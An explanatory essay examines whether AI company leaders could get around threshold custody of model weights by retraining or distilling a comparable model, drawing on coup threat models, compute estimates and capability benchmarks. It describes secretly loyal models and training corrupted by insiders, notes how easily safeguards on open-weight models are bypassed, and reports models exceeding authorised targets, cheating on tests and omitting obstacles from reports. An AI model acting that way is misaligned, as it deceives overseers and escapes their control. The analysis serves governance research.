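# Retraining and distillation as ways for AI company leaders to get around custody of model weights

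## What weight custody protects, and the argument that leaders can get around it

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the code that runs them can use the model, change it or pass it on. Companies that build frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time, guard their weights against theft. Some proposals would also have them guard the weights against their own leaders, the few people who can direct a company's staff, computing power and training decisions. Under the proposed arrangement, called weight custody, nobody, including the chief executive, could use or copy the weights without the consent of designated custodians.

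The leaders whom custody is meant to restrain also control the means of making models. They might train another model as good as the locked one, or teach a new model from the locked model's answers. If either is easy, custody protects little beyond the weights file itself. If both are slow, expensive or conspicuous, custody delays anyone who wants to get around it and makes the attempt visible to others. Which is true depends partly on how training works and partly on who inside and outside the company would notice and object.

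### Weights, checkpoints and the stages of training

A language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and weights, which are the billions of adjustable numbers used in those operations. Training begins with random weights. The training program gives the model some text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Over trillions of words, these adjustments produce a model that can write, translate and program. Engineers call the processing power used in training "compute" and measure it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations.

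Pretraining, the long first stage, trains a model on general data such as web pages, books and code. The resulting model continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. The later stages, together called post-training, use worked examples and rewards for good answers to teach the model skills, reasoning and rules of conduct. During post-training, the developer teaches the model to refuse certain requests, and then puts monitoring software around it. A guardrail-free model has neither the trained refusals nor the monitoring.

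During a training run, the program regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, partly so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. By the time a company releases a model, it holds many checkpoints, from half-trained versions to the finished product and its internal variants. Custody has to cover all of them to protect much, because if it covered only the released version, leaders could take the last checkpoint from pretraining and redo only the post-training, this time without training the model to refuse.

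Custody is appealing partly because so much of a model's value is concentrated in its weights. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, describes the weights as in effect a single computer file, and treats access to that file as equivalent to having trained the model oneself without the expense. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* that these files are terabytes in size for frontier models, which makes unauthorised copying easier to detect or prevent. It adds that most uses of a model do not require free access to the full weights. A company can let almost everyone use the model through an interface that accepts questions and returns answers.

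### Threshold custody

If one person held the only key to the weights, that person would have the power that custody is meant to take away. Threshold custody instead requires at least k of n keyholders to agree before anyone can use the weights. In a 3-of-5 arrangement, for example, the keyholders could be the chief executive, the company's head of security, an independent director, an outside auditor and an official of a government institute. The chief executive would need the consent of two other keyholders to use the weights. If two keyholders fell ill, lost their keys or refused, the other three could still keep the business running, so it would take three refusals to block a request.

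The independence of the keyholders matters more than how many of them must consent. If the chief executive can dismiss the head of security at will, the leadership starts with two consents and needs only one more. If three of the five keyholders are employees whom the chief executive can dismiss and replace, the arrangement does not restrain the leadership.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the classic method for dividing a key in this way in his short 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret*. The custodians first encrypt the weights, so that they have to guard a short key instead of terabytes of numbers. Shamir's method then turns the key into five shares. Any three of them determine the key exactly, while any two leave every possible key as likely as it was before, however much compute the two holders have. The method works because it takes three points to fix a parabola, just as it takes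 two to fix a straight line. Each share is in effect one point on a parabola, and the key is the place where the curve crosses the vertical axis. With only two points, the curve could still cross that axis anywhere.

Secret sharing can leave a key vulnerable while it is being used. When three holders combine their shares, the complete key exists on some machine, and whoever controls that machine may be able to keep it. More recent schemes use the shares in a joint computation without ever combining them. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a study of software agents that handle digital assets, calls such schemes threshold custody. Several shares must participate in each authorisation, so a break-in at one machine does less harm. The study judges these schemes fast and reliable enough for practical use, and lists isolating keys inside special hardware as a separate option.

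Model weights are harder to keep in custody than the signing keys of a digital wallet. A signing key is small and is used only for an instant, whereas a model in service has to stay loaded in the memory of many chips all day. RAND lists this need for constant availability among the limits on how far a company can isolate a model. Keyholders cannot vote on every customer query, so in practice they would have to approve a standing arrangement that specifies the checkpoint, the machines it runs on, the interface and the logs. Under such an arrangement, staff and leaders can still use the model every day, but none of them can remove the weights.

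### Why lock weights against a company's own leaders

A company has ordinary commercial reasons to lock its weights against thieves, but the argument for locking them against its own chief executive is political. *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought in April 2025, sets out that argument at length. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, which it judged far beyond the systems of the time. Anyone who wants to seize a state has so far needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse. AI that can do their work weakens that check. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect leaders of AI projects to be among the most likely plotters, along with heads of state and military officials.

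Control of a model could help such a leader by giving them exclusive access to its capabilities. Forethought expects companies to restrict their most dangerous capabilities, first from the public and then from most employees, for good safety reasons. These restrictions may not bind the chief executive, who could demand unmonitored use by arguing that it raises productivity or reduces legal liability. Employees would find it hard to refuse. Senior figures can also steer compute towards their own projects. In the extreme case, one person would have a very large number of expert systems working on a private plan, and nobody else would have anything comparable. A model without guardrails would suit such a plan best, because one with working refusals might decline to help.

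A secret loyalty, by contrast, is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve one person or group. The model behaves normally in tests and in ordinary work, but acts for that person or group when the opportunity arises. Forethought describes a scenario in which a chief executive orders obedient AI systems to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which then build it into later ones, until one of these controls military equipment. Forethought is also concerned about AI workforces that openly obey one leader, a danger it considers most serious in armed forces.

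This argument rests on scenarios, the history of coups and laboratory demonstrations of models with hidden goals, rather than on an observed attempt inside an AI company. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, whether by a company or by the government, at about 10 per cent and called the number "very made up". He thinks a company has an advantage over a head of state because it has exclusive access to its own models by default, and he sees few effective checks on the chief executives of AI companies. Secret loyalties are harder for a company, because someone might find a new testing method years later and apply it to stored weights. The plotters would have to make sure that nobody outside their control could ever run such tests.

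Because of this threat model, Forethought makes an unusual demand of security staff: their measures should be "robust to even the most senior insiders". The techniques it suggests for guardrail-free models include permissions that require several parties to agree, which is the idea behind threshold custody.

Custody of model weights protects against copying and later tampering better than it protects against corrupted training. Davidson distinguishes read access, which is needed to copy weights, from edit access, which is needed to change what a model is disposed to do. He says much of information security at AI companies has concentrated on the first. Custodians who control every checkpoint can stop a leader from running a private copy without guardrails, and can stop anyone from altering a finished model. But they cannot tell from the file alone whether anyone corrupted the training run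 that produced it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists synthetic training data, the exercises used in post-training, evaluations, and the training code itself as ways an insider or a misbehaving model could corrupt a later generation of models. If that happens before the custodians lock the weights, they will be protecting a model that already has the hidden loyalty.

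### The thief and the leader

Most writing on weight security is about threats from people other than a company's leaders. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes attackers ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states, and finds that some developers have committed to securing their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) treats insiders as a leading danger, but as thieves or recruits of a foreign state. Its example is a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets to benefit China. The stolen material included custom hardware designs and software for training advanced models, so even a thief may want the means of making models as well as the models themselves.

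*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains why insiders are hard to exclude. Many teams work on data collection, pretraining and post-training, so many people end up with access to the weights. The paper recommends close control of identity and access, with a dedicated team that monitors who accesses what and looks for anomalies. This is a sensible defense against an engineer with a grudge, but it is less effective against the executive the team reports to, unless the team also answers to someone else.

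RAND's reason for putting weights first shows how different the two cases are. According to RAND, a model's weights combine everything that is hard about building a frontier model: the compute, the training data, and the company's accumulated improvements in algorithms. An attacker would have to assemble all of those inputs to reproduce the weights, but one who steals them needs only the model's architecture and the compute to run it. In 2024, RAND put the cost of that compute at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The architecture is hard to keep secret, and the attacker may be able to infer it from the weights.

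Locking up the weights forces a thief who could have had a model almost for free to spend as much as a frontier developer's whole programme costs. Company leaders already have the data centres, data, code and staff, so the lock costs them only what it takes to use these again. RAND's study was not meant to cover the possibility that leaders would train a replacement model. It deals with the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It acknowledges that the confidentiality of training data and source code, the integrity of models and the misuse of legitimate interfaces also matter, but leaves them to others.

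A more radical technical design has the same limit. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes that many parties train and run a model jointly, with the model split among them and its pieces changed over time, so that pieces collected at different moments do not fit together. No participant ever holds the whole model. But the design's security rests on an explicit assumption that any attacker, or coalition of attackers, has far less compute than the joint project requires. That may well be true of volunteers on a network, but it might not be true of a frontier company's leaders if the model is of a size that the company trains routinely.

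### The argument in four premises

These observations suggest a general argument against relying on weight custody. The argument rests on the idea of a comparable model, meaning one good enough for the use that custody is meant to prevent, even if it doesn't match the locked model.

1. What matters to the leadership is capability, not one particular file. A comparable model will do.
2. Whoever controls compute, data and code can train a comparable model.
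3. Whoever may use the locked model can distill a comparable model from it.
4. The leadership can do one of these things before others notice and stop it.

Therefore a lock on existing checkpoints does not constrain a determined leadership.

The second premise is about retraining, which means producing a new model with the company's own inputs, from scratch or from an earlier checkpoint. The third premise concerns distillation, or training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher).

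The argument in this form is a reconstruction from parts that appear separately in print, and none of the works discussed here combines them. Premise 2 is nearest to RAND's remark that an attacker with the compute, the data and the algorithms could reproduce the weights. RAND is writing about outsiders and gives this as a reason to protect weights before anything else. Applied to people who already have all three, it becomes a reason to doubt how much the protection achieves. *Unextractable Protocol Models* comes close to premise 1. It considers an attacker who never extracts the weights but uses information gained by taking part to build a model of equivalent performance, and it concedes that the scheme is not economically viable if a small group of individuals can afford to do this. Work related to premise 3 studies outsiders who try to copy a model by querying it, which *Open Problems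 in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists among the threats that still need measurement and defences.

Forethought contributes most to premise 4. It expects that once AI systems can do AI research, a small group could develop increasingly advanced models without involving other people and could conceal how capable those models are. It also warns that technical staff fine-tune models (give them a short further round of training) all the time, and that any round of fine-tuning might produce a model that breaks the original rules. That warning concerns people who already have some access to weights, so it supports a narrower conclusion than the one above. The reconstruction adds the step from these separate points to the claim that custody fails against a company's leaders.

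The argument needs only one of the two methods, retraining or distillation, to work, so showing that distillation yields a poor copy does not refute it if retraining remains open. Likewise, a safeguard against one method may not block the other. Compute custody, an arrangement under which large uses of compute need the consent of someone outside the leadership, would obstruct retraining but might miss a distillation run small enough to fall under the limit. Tight limits on questions to the locked model would obstruct distillation but not retraining. A company could also combine the two, for instance by retraining from an early checkpoint that the custodians forgot and using the locked model's answers in post-training.

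Premises 1 and 4 have no such substitutes. If the leadership needs the specific model in custody, a comparable one does not help, however easily the company can make it. And if the work takes long enough, and enough people see it, a board, a group of employees or a government has a chance to step in, and custody has served its purpose by forcing the delay. But premise 4 still holds if the staff who notice an unexplained training run have no power to halt it and nobody to tell.

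The argument also requires at least one route to produce a good enough model within the time that the leadership has. Suppose that retraining gives an excellent model but takes several months and is easy to notice, while distillation takes two weeks and attracts little attention but gives a weak model. The leadership could then obtain a comparable model or act before anyone notices, but the argument would fail because neither route allows both.

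The conclusion also covers only "determined" leaders. Forethought suspects that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act if they already had the means but would not set out to build them. A chief executive of that kind might use a guardrail-free checkpoint stored on the company's servers but never order a secret training run to replace it. Custody of the weights could therefore help a good deal against such a person, even if all four premises are true.

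Whether premise 1 holds also depends heavily on what the leader wants the model for. Any sufficiently capable model can give private advice on strategy or help with hacking, so for those uses the premise seems to hold. But if the leader wants to command systems that an army already runs, a second model in the company's data centre does not provide that control until the army installs it.

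## What counts as a comparable model

Premise 1 is that a comparable model is good enough. Whether that is true depends on what the leader needs the replacement to match, which might be the locked model's skill at a given task, its lead over everyone else, the amount of work it can do, or its conduct, including what it refuses to do. A replacement can match the locked model in one of these respects and fall well short in another.

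### The same skill at a given task

A replacement model only has to be good enough for the job the leader wants done, such as breaking into a certain kind of software. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested GLM-5.3 on such a job in autumn 2026. GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights, and better closed models existed at the time. Software makers often publish a security fix before the update reaches users, and the researchers had the model work backwards from such fixes to a usable attack. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it compromised six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, with no human input. The researchers worked offline in a sealed environment and could not repeat the result with Chrome. Still, a leader who wanted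 only the Firefox attack would not have needed access to a stronger model's weights.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and multi-step tasks that made Anthropic's business grow quickly.

Two models that match on one task may not match on another. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into a single score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167, so a leader who wanted to automate coding would have found Astra slightly worse despite its higher overall score.

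The choice of test matters even within one field. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known security flaws, with a score of 84.5 per cent. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses an index that combines several cybersecurity benchmarks, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

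### The same lead over everyone else

Someone who wants to overpower other people has to be ahead of them, and skill alone doesn't ensure that. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help. The company gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that similarly capable models had reached the public.

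GLM-5.3 may therefore have roughly the skill that Mythos Preview had in April, but anyone who downloads it faces defenders who have had five months to repair the flaws they found. Anthropic's count covers flaws found, not flaws repaired. The more flaws defenders repaired, the fewer ways in an equally skilled attacker would have.

Forethought thinks a coup is significantly more likely if one project has much more powerful AI than its competitors. It also expects secret loyalties to be especially hard to detect if the project is technologically far ahead of the bodies that oversee it. A replacement model that only equals what those bodies already have gives a plotter neither advantage.

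### The same amount of work

Two models can be equally skilled and still do very different amounts of work on the same chips. A company's daily output depends on how much compute it has and how much each task uses. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on a general index of ability at about 15 per cent of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). If custodians held Sol and the leadership had only Astra, the leadership's replacement would be equally skilled but would do about a seventh of the work for the same money.

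Prices include profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to compute. The replacement can also be the cheaper model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, compared pairs of models by their cost on cybersecurity tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28.

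Volume matters because Forethought's scenarios involve enormous workforces. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of an expert-level system, if each copy used compute as efficiently as a human brain. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports a separate upper estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist worldwide, assuming they run on cheap models. If a replacement model needed ten times the compute per task, the same data centres would support a tenth of the workforce. A chief executive who openly controlled all of a company's chips might accept that loss, but it would be a much bigger problem for one who had to hide the work on a small share of them.

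### The same conduct

Some models differ mainly in which requests they refuse. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 for general use in November 2026, and Claude Mythos 5.2 for organisations that pass its checks. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on a software website, describes Mythos as the same underlying model as Fable, with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. A replacement for Mythos could match its skill and still be no help to a leader planning a cyberattack if it had Fable's safeguards.

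Someone who holds a model's weights can usually remove its refusals easily. AISI notes that further training can often reverse them, and its testers simply retried a few times when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI had much the same experience with other open-weight models.

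Making sure that a model does what its user wants and nothing else is harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model stays within its authorised target when the task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in its public service, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own results, published to promote Astra. Even so, a model that behaves like Sol would be dangerous for a plotter to use, because it might attack something the plotter never mentioned and attract attention. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a related fault in GLM-5.3, which violated its instructions in tests by the security company Irregular.

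The requirement is strictest if the leader wants to swap one model for another in secret. If a government department already relies on the locked model and a chief executive wants to replace it with a secretly loyal one, the substitute has to behave like the original in everyday work, or the staff may notice. Even openly announced successors change in small ways. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two GPT-6.2 models resembled GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment but more often left known obstacles out of their reports on finished work. OpenAI also adjusted what the new models refuse. Customers expect such differences in a new version, but without an announcement they would have reason to ask questions.

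### How a locked checkpoint ages

A locked checkpoint keeps the skills it had when the custodians locked it, while other models improve. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with a score of 150.0 when it was released on 7 August 2025. OpenAI passed that score on 7 October, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it on 18 November with 153.5. By 20 April 2026, Epoch AI listed a downloadable model, Kimi K2.6, at 151.6. On 9 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best.

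If custodians had locked GPT-5 on its release day, fifteen months later they would have been guarding a model 24 points behind the frontier. About 8 points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Small differences on the index mean little. Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5 is 146 to 158, so Kimi K2.6 may not be better than GPT-5, and the figure for GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 to 169 between two Epoch publications. A 24-point gap is too large for such errors to explain.

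GPT-5's short time at the top was typical. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the ECI changed hands 17 times after February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year, and OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months. A model that drops to second place by one point is still nearly as useful as before, so these figures overstate how fast a model's skills go out of date. They are a better guide to how long a company can count on having the best model.

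Open-weight models give a different measure of how quickly a locked model ages, because a company leader can download one once it reaches the locked model's level. Epoch estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind the leading model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index.

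That method favours the open-weight models. It repeatedly resamples the benchmark results, recalculates the scores, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if that model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have a higher central estimate, the lag grew to six months. Epoch also warns that it may be understating the gap, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies do not always release their best models. If the leadership of such a company is keeping an unreleased model secured, outsiders would take longer to match it than the public lag suggests.

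The lag also varies by skill. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the model, released in June 2026, comparable to a closed model from the previous December in overall ability but to one from February in cybersecurity. AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short cybersecurity tasks and by almost seven on long simulated attacks. Open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025.

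More recent results for particular skills are at the upper end of that range. Barry's October 2026 estimate for cybersecurity is six to seven months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September result of about seven months for visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The tests differ too much to show whether the general lag is growing, but they suggest that four months is optimistic for someone waiting to download a substitute for a particular purpose.

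### What a late substitute is worth

If the task has a fixed difficulty, a delay of four to seven months may only make the leader wait. Forethought mentions propaganda and the search for weak points in a constitution among the uses of AI in a power grab. Finding those weak points does not get harder when a better model comes out, so a model somewhat below the frontier could still find them. For work of this kind, premise 1 looks sound, and the leader may not even have to train a model.

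The same delay can ruin a plan that depends on being ahead. By the time the substitute is ready, rival companies and government defenders may be using stronger models and may have fixed the vulnerabilities that the locked model would have exploited. A chief executive who needed to defeat an army's cyber defences would gain little from a model that only matched the best available months earlier.

Few real plans fall entirely on one side. Opposing lawyers can use newer models to answer the constitutional argument, so even that contest depends partly on how the two sides' models compare. Defenders, meanwhile, benefit from their advantage only if they use it. The Firefox attacks worked because published fixes had not yet reached users, and Bogaart and colleagues say that such delays are common in other browsers, phones and routers. An older model can therefore do a lot of harm to an institution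 that is slow to update its software.

### Capabilities that only the best model has

Premise 1 is weakest when a capability exists in only one model. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. No open-weight model could have replaced it in the spring of 2026. If Anthropic's leaders had wanted to use that skill, locking the weights would have stopped them for a while. Capabilities can also appear without much warning. In *AI #197*, thezvi argues that AI will gain some that nobody had considered in advance, and that a few could be terrifying if they spread quickly. If only one model could break commonly used encryption, and its weights were locked, they would be irreplaceable for the time being.

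But the leaders of the company that made such a model also direct the development of its successor, which is the model most likely to have the same rare skill, probably in a stronger form. Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 and then, seven months after the original, with Mythos 5.2. OpenAI surpassed GPT-5 in only two months. Once the successor exists, it matters more than the locked weights, and custody that doesn't extend to new models no longer protects the capability that justified locking them.

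This answer has limits, because a successor may not be better at everything. According to thezvi's account, GPT-6.2 did slightly worse on one group of OpenAI's biological tests and slightly better on a harder group. Getting a successor also means waiting weeks or months and covering the cost of another training run. A leader whose plot had to succeed sooner would still need the locked model. A leader who could wait would do better to take control of the successor while it was in training.

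## Training a comparable model again

Premise 2 is that whoever controls compute, data and code can train a comparable model. A frontier company has already trained at least one model of that standard, so it could presumably train another. How much custody constrains the leaders depends on how much of the company's compute retraining would use, how long it would take, and how much of the original work they could skip.

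### What goes into a training run

Besides compute, a training run needs data, code, practice tasks and people who know how to combine them. The pretraining data runs to trillions of tokens, which staff have collected, filtered and mixed in proportions they tested beforehand. The code includes the architecture, the training program and the software that coordinates many thousands of chips. The practice tasks are for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. A typical task is a faulty program and a test that passes once the model has fixed the program.

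These other inputs are expensive. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts data-related spending at OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars, including spending on practice tasks. But the company keeps what it has bought, so leaders who wanted to train a second model could reuse the same files.

A large supply of chips does not make up for weaker methods. According to the AI newsletter Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had made. Leaders who retrained their own company's model would not have that problem.

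### The compute and the time

For language models, a simple rule gives the approximate compute:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the model's individual weights. To predict the next token, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six per weight for every token. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and the rule counts only those.

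DeepSeek-V3 is a convenient check because the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed technical report on it in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reported that pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, so each of its Nvidia H800 chips did about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

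Frontier runs are much larger. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) named Grok 4 the largest model to date by Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch puts its training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 150 times that of DeepSeek-V3.

Suppose a company uses 200,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 for a run of that size, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of its maximum. Together they do 8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and finish in 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days. A leader who could divert only 20,000 chips would need about two years. If better methods then cut the required compute by a factor of ten, those 20,000 chips would also finish in about 72 days.

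The figure of 72 days could easily be too high or too low. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, which would be only 51 days on 200,000 chips. That estimate relies largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch describes as often vague. The run could also take longer than 72 days, because reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently. The model has to generate long answers before it can learn from them. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that reinforcement learning achieves 5 to 20 per cent of a chip's maximum speed. If half the operations in the example were reinforcement learning at 10 per cent, the run would take about six months. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed a run of 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s.

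Leading companies now have far more than 200,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Anthropic 1.19 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 615,000. A tenth of OpenAI's total could have completed a training run of Grok 4's size in about 83 days, if those chips had been in one place and free. But about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served its users, and the rest had to support all its research. Money would be less of an obstacle, since OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, a hundred times what Epoch estimates Grok 4 cost to train.

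Few compute figures are available to put into the formula for the closed models of 2026. In July 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known run. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for "probably Mythos 5". If this guess is right, 200,000 chips would need a little over six months to repeat the run. Estimates for earlier closed models are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 but marks the figure as speculative, which its *Data on AI Models* defines as accurate within a factor of 30 in either direction. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from 5 × 10²⁴ to 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

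Older models are much easier to train again. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that figure for one month and expected a single site to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. If the weights of a model that old were locked, its makers could train a comparable one with very little of their computing capacity.

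### How fast the requirement falls

Better algorithms and better data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the requirement halves about every eight months, or falls a little under threefold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the rounded threefold rate in an example where a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024.

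Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of ability. They then measured how ability rose with compute within three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained each family with a single set of methods. Where newer frontier models were better than their compute alone would predict, they attributed the difference to better methods. Results differed so much across the three families that the overall range ran from no gain to fiftyfold.

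The highest figures are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. The paper tracks the least compute that any developer needed to reach each level of ability between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was sixteenfold a year, and an average weighted by the author's own judgement was about sixtyfold. The author expected a smaller fall the following year, perhaps twentyfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

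Two informal guesses lie in between. Epoch's newsletter gives about tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. At any of these rates, a tenfold fall takes one year divided by the base-10 logarithm of the rate.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until it has fallen tenfold |
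|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 3x | about 26 months |
| Amodei's guess | about 4x | about 20 months |
| Ho and colleagues | about 6x | about 15 months |
| Epoch AI | about 10x | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | 16x | about 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | about 60x | about 7 months |

MIRI's measure best fits the position of a leader who is retraining, because the leader also wants to reach a level that somebody has already reached. But it probably overstates what that leader could save. Models can do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, and some smaller models owe part of their ability to training on the output of larger ones, whose compute developers usually don't count. In a LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one commenter thought a yearly fall of 16 to 26 times was reasonable, or slightly high,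 for the cost of reaching a benchmark score, but too high for catch-up progress in general.

Frontier companies also can't repeat some of the measured gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern language models with the LSTM, an architecture that was common before the Transformer. In very small training runs, all the improvements tested together reduced the compute needed about eightfold. The saving grew with the size of the run, and at the scale of 2023 models, the switch to the Transformer accounted for 72 per cent of it, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Every frontier company made both changes years ago, so a leader who retrains a model in 2026 can't use them to reduce the compute further.

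The evidence for that pattern is limited, though. The largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Epoch AI notes that the conclusions about 2023 models extrapolate from them by five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out gains from post-training. Epoch suspects that better data accounts for much of the recent progress, and a leader could use that data in a repeat run as soon as the company had it.

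If methods are improving, a leader with 20,000 chips who faces a two-year run would finish sooner by waiting while the company's researchers improve the methods, then training for a shorter time. If the computing requirement falls r-fold each year, waiting w years shortens a run of T years to T ÷ rʷ. The total time, w + T ÷ rʷ, is smallest when the run lasts 1 ÷ ln r years. At threefold a year, the leader would wait about eight and a half months, train for eleven, and finish after about 19 and a half months instead of 24. At tenfold a year, the wait would be about eight months and the run five, for a total of 13. Epoch AI uses trends in algorithms, chip prices and budgets in a similar way to estimate the longest training run that makes economic sense.

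The leader could also accept a weaker model. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, multiplying training compute by ten raises a model's ability by about 0.39 points if the methods stay the same. Frontier models improved by about 0.55 points a year. A run with a tenth of the compute would therefore produce a model about eight months behind the locked one, or six to ten months depending on which Llama family the estimate is based on. The 20,000 chips could finish this smaller run in 72 days.

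For many purposes, retraining from scratch would not be worth the trouble. Epoch put the average lag of open-weight models at four to six months in early 2026, so the leader might do as well or better by downloading one. Retraining is most useful to someone who can use a large part of a company's compute, or who can wait a year or more for better methods.

### Why a second run costs less than the first

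Most of the compute used to develop a model is used before the final training run starts. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models. Epoch based the estimate on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the end of the year, and on its own guesses about the size of the training runs.

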